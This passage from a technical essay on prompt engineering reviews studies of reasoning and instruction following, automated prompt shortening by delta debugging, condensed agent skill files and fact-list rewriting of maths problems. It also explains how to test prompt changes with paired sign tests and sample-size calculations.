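| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

For Hunyuan-7B, the average did not change, although the results flipped for almost a quarter of the prompts. The models ran without random sampling, as in the Luxembourg study, so any small change to the prompt might have caused some of these flips.

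In the Qwen3 models, reasoning helped with rules about the whole answer, such as reaching a required word count, but hurt with rules that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas or writing only in lower case. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split would be unconvincing by itself. But the same split then held for all four Hunyuan models, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on the first kind of rule and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 on the second.

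Longer answers explain much of the harm. If each word has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a 150-word answer has an 86% chance of following the rule throughout, and a 300-word answer only 74%. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers with similar lengths, the loss on the second kind of rule shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. For rules about the whole answer, Senthil Kumar found almost no correlation between how closely the reasoning dealt with a rule and whether the final answer obeyed it.

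Results for some rules differ between the two IFEval studies. Li and colleagues list exceeding a word limit as a typical failure after reasoning, but the Qwen3 models followed word-count rules better when they reasoned. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an instruction to repeat the user's request only when it reasoned, whereas reasoning made the Qwen3 models worse at this rule. A developer can't tell from the type of rule alone whether reasoning will help a particular model. For code and other formal output, a program can check most such rules after the model has answered, whether or not it reasoned.

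## Finding the smallest prompt that works

A developer who suspects that a prompt is too long can delete some of it and check whether the model still does the task. Szeider made such a cut, replacing a much longer guide with one of under 50 lines. A program can do this more thoroughly by trying one deletion after another and keeping those that cause no visible drop in performance.

### Deleting until the output changes

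*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies such a search to a prompt for turning programming requests into logic. The model receives two successive versions of a student's request for a Python function. It must list the constraints in each version, such as "takes a list of numbers as input", and label them C1, C2 and so on. It then combines the labels in an expression like P1 → (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3), which means that the first version requires all three constraints. The prompt includes a worked example of 1,749 characters, which the search tries to shorten.

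The search method, delta debugging, comes from software testing, where it finds the part of an input that crashes a program. Suppose the example has four sentences, A to D, and only A and D are needed to preserve the model's output. The search first tries each half alone (AB, then CD), then each sentence alone. None of these preserves the output, so it tries leaving out one sentence at a time. B is the first sentence it can remove without changing the output, and it removes C in the next round. It stops at A and D because removing either one now changes the output. The result is minimal only in this sense, and a different order of deletions might have led to a shorter prompt.

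The researchers counted a deletion as harmless if, in both of two runs, the model gave the same constraints for two pairs of requests as it had with the full example. They then ran each final prompt ten times.

| Model | Removed at temperature 0 | All ten runs matched | Removed at temperature 0.5 | All ten runs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | yes | 55.1% | no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.5% | yes | 72.8% | yes |
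| Mistral Small 24B | 38.4% | no | 49.7% | yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.4% | yes | 55.7% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | yes | 84.3% | no |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.8% | no | 78.4% | yes |

On average, the search removed 65.3% of the characters. It cut the most text from notes on how the two versions of a request relate, and kept labels and constraints more often. Larger models generally needed less of the example, but Gemma needed less than Mistral Small, which is over twice its size.

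At a temperature of zero, four of the six models kept full accuracy. At 0.5 only three did, and Gemma was the only model to succeed at both settings. Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small failed at zero. In one pair of requests, Qwen2.5 72B found four and five constraints, where it had found five and six with the full example. It also wrote one expression in words instead of symbols, which the researchers counted as correct but a strict grader would not. Mistral Small left out one of the expressions in nine of ten runs.

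Mistral's failure is odd because the search had accepted that prompt after two matching outputs. The prompt may have passed by chance. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 1% chance of passing this check, and testing many deletions makes it more likely that the search will accept an unreliable prompt.

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own output for the full example, so the experiment couldn't show that a shorter prompt was better. The ten runs also used the same two pairs of requests that had guided the search. Llama 3.3 70B's prompt at temperature zero was only about 29 tokens long, which may be enough for those requests but not for others. The experiment is good evidence that much of the example was redundant, but it provides little evidence about how the short versions would handle new requests.

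A prompt shortened for one model often worked less well on another. Running each of six models' shortened prompts on the other five gave 30 combinations. At temperature zero, eight produced no valid output and the other 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy. The average falls to 57% if the eight failures count as zero. Gemma's prompt, at about 90 tokens, averaged 96.7% on the other five models. Qwen2.5 32B's prompt was shorter and worked on none of the other five. Leaving more in the prompt than the current model needs is therefore safer for anyone who expects to change models.

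The same search can find which words cause a wrong answer, by deleting text for as long as the answer stays wrong. The check then has to test for that particular error. In the workshop problem, the sentence about last year leads to a false optimum of 22. If the search deletes both that sentence and the rule that x is at most 6, the answer is still wrong, but it is now 30 and has a different cause. *SEDCoT* (2026), which describes a system for translating COBOL programs, raises the same problem with shortened test inputs. If the check only separates passes from failures, the search can end on a short input that fails for an unrelated reason, and the model may then write too narrow a repair. The system therefore shows the model the full input first and the shortened one only in the last round.

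### Shorter skill files for agents

In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a larger reduction on skills, which are instruction files that a coding agent loads when a request matches their description. For each of 600 skills, a language model sorted the paragraphs by type. It condensed the rules and kept them in the main file, and moved examples, templates and background to separate files that the agent could open. This shortened the main files by 39% on average.

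On test tasks, agents averaged 0.684 with no skill, 0.722 with the original skill and 0.742 with the short version. Scores rose for 25.3% of the skills and fell for 14.0%. Gao and colleagues see this as a sign that the extra text had distracted the agents.

The testing method may account for some of that gain. When a short version did worse than the original on a test task, the system moved back the text that seemed to be missing and reran the tasks, up to twice. Because the tasks were rerun only after a worse result, chance variation could favour the short versions. In a separate comparison on 50 skills, the short versions scored slightly below the originals (0.909 against 0.921).

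That comparison is clearer evidence that the choice of text matters. When the researchers cut the same skills to the same length in cruder ways, asking a language model to shorten them gave 0.866, cutting off the end gave 0.791, and deleting random sentences gave 0.694.

### Solving from a list of facts

Instead of deleting text, a model can write a shorter problem and solve that. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, split the work into two steps. In their example, an apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily. The question is what two apples and two pears cost. A first prompt turns this into a numbered list:

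1. Price per apple: $2
2. Price per pear: 1.5 × price per apple
3. Question: total cost of 2 apples and 2 pears

A second prompt contains only the list, and the model reasons from that list to the answer, $10. This method gives the model a new, short prompt, as the recitation method for long prompts does, but it rewrites the facts instead of copying them.

The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, and the table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter version. Each cell gives pass@5 (at least one correct answer in five attempts) and the average number of tokens per answer.

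| Problems | Original wording | List written by GPT-5 mini | List written by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy word problems) | 97.0%, 1,487 | 95.7%, 476 | 94.0%, 581 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with odd numbers) | 71.9%, 4,429 | 77.0%, 1,838 | 70.5%, 1,963 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.4%, 4,931 | 98.6%, 2,437 | 98.0%, 2,526 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 86.7%, 12,697 | 83.3%, 10,593 | 80.0%, 9,389 |
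| AIME 2025 | 80.0%, 16,185 | 76.7%, 12,788 | 76.7%, 11,695 |

The list version used half to two thirds fewer tokens on the first three sets, but its prompt also included instructions to use only the given facts and to cite them by number. With the same short instruction for both versions of MATH-500, the model used 4,246 tokens on the original wording and 3,184 on the list, a saving of 25%. About half of the reported saving on that set therefore comes from the instructions. The layout mattered less, as running the same facts together without a list raised the count only from 2,437 to 2,707.

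The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because pass@5 hides moderate losses. A user who takes the first answer could see a much larger drop than the one in the table.

The one clear gain, on GSM-Hard, came from how the model handled implausible numbers. GSM-Hard replaces the ordinary numbers in its problems with strange ones. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she bakes with 4,933,828 of them. Given the original wording, the model treated that number as a typing error and answered $16.13. Given the list, it used the number as written and reached the expected answer of −$9,867,630. Struppek and colleagues note that adding an instruction to take numbers as given might have produced the same gain with the original wording. The gain also disappeared when the model wrote its own lists.

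The method fails when the list leaves something out. In rare cases, the extraction dropped an instruction to give the answer as a percentage, and the model answered 0.05 instead of 5%. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced a list in the required format less than 2% of the time. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 90.2% to 24.4% with its own lists, but only to 87.2% with GPT-5 mini's. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 41.2% of the problems when given the small model's lists, so extraction caused much of the drop.

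Accuracy also did not improve on the AIME problems, which contain little to cut. Each set has only 30 problems, so the 14-billion-parameter model's drop in accuracy with GPT-5 mini's lists is one problem per set. The largest model solved two fewer problems on one set and three fewer on the other. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to rewrite a problem that is already terse.

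A prompt can keep the original question beside the list as a safeguard. On MATH-500, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 99.2% and still used 41% fewer tokens than the original wording alone. None of these tests included distractors designed to resemble the real facts, the kind that made the retrieval system fail in *GSM-∞*.

### Testing one piece of context

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers, recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations. It reports that leaner standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% in some of the company's own coding tests. The guide doesn't give the number of tasks and advises developers to check the effect on their own work.

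A test that can support a decision needs a few more steps:

1. Choose one piece of text, and tasks that played no part in writing or shortening the prompt.
2. Run every task with and without the piece, using the same model, settings and grader.
3. Take several samples of each task in each condition. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the temperature setting, so they can't use it to reduce the randomness of that model.
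4. Record each answer as correct, wrong or unreadable.
5. Decide each task by majority, then count the flips in both directions.

The fourth step matters because the share of failures that produce no usable answer varies widely. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), 134 of 220 failures on constraint problems were programs that didn't run. On a set of planning problems, all 187 failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

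Suppose the test has 200 tasks. When the developer adds a paragraph to the prompt, 18 tasks go from pass to fail and 8 go from fail to pass. The pass rate falls by (18 − 8)/200, or 5 percentage points.

The exact two-sided sign test, which statisticians also call the exact McNemar test for data of this kind, checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If the paragraph has no effect, each of the 26 flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The other 174 tasks drop out because they don't favour either prompt. The probability of 18 or more heads in 26 tosses is 2,533,987/67,108,864, or about 0.038. An equally large imbalance in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure:

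p = 2 × 0.038 ≈ 0.08

A harmless paragraph would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided in about one of every 13 tests. That probability, about 0.08, is low enough to justify looking further but above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses an approximate version of the test, based on (b − c)²/(b + c), which here gives 100/26 ≈ 3.85 and a p-value just under 0.05. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found the same disagreement between the formulas when comparing two real models, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054. The evidence is equally weak by either formula, so the choice of formula shouldn't determine the conclusion.

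More tasks would. To find out how many, Kotawala uses a standard formula:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The first number sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the second sets the chance of detecting a true effect at 80%. δ is the drop to detect, here 0.05, and σ² is the variance of the change per task, which is the flip rate minus δ², or 0.13 − 0.0025 = 0.1275. The formula gives about 400 tasks, twice as many as in the example. With 400 tasks and the same proportions of flips, the counts would be 36 and 16, and p would be about 0.008. Detecting a drop half as large at the same flip rate would take about 1,600 tasks. A first result may exaggerate the effect, so it is safer to set δ to the smallest drop worth avoiding.

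Even a small net change can be statistically significant if most of the changed answers shift in the same direction. In *FutureBench* (2026), changing the prompt made DeepSeek-V3 adopt a false answer on 22 of 902 questions and stop doing so on 5. The net change was 1.9 percentage points (p = 0.002).

Running each of 200 tasks five times makes the result for each task steadier, but it doesn't replace testing more tasks. Unreadable answers can also change the conclusion. If the grader couldn't read 7 of the 18 new failures, that leaves 11 new failures against 8 new successes, which is no evidence that the model solves problems less well. The 7 unreadable answers suggest a fault in the output format, which is usually easier to fix. A developer who tests ten harmless pieces of text separately has about a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, so any piece that appears to lower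 accuracy needs a second test on new tasks.

### Text that is dangerous to cut

Developers rarely know in advance which text matters, unlike the researchers who cut tool responses down to the needed JSON fields. The safest instructions to remove are those the model would follow without being told. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements, using 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in special circumstances.

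Models also met fewer requirements when the prompt stated many at once. The models tested, which are now old, met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated them one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 together. A search that chose which requirements to state raised the average by 3.8 points on separate test examples and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

A prompt selected this way may not work as well after a change of model. After model updates, scores for unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as scores for stated ones to fall by more than 20 points. The prompt still needs retesting when the new model is more capable. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to what its context contains, and unclear guidance in a skill file may make it stop early.

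Even a highly capable model cannot guess some of the facts it needs. A program that reads the answer may require a percentage, a particular field name or a date in a fixed order, and a model that solves the problem perfectly will still fail without that information. OpenAI advised developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract", and an output schema is part of that contract. Examples can also contain rules that appear nowhere else. In the skill experiment, examples had implicitly defined the expected behaviour, and the recurring failure arose when the system moved them to another file.

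Rules for edge cases are the easiest to cut by mistake, because an ordinary test can hardly detect the loss. Suppose a sentence tells the model what to return for an empty list, and only 2 of 200 tasks include one. If both tasks fail after the cut, the pass rate falls by one percentage point, and the sign test gives p = 0.5. The test needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. Showing that the prompt works without the rule therefore requires a separate set of tasks, all with empty lists.
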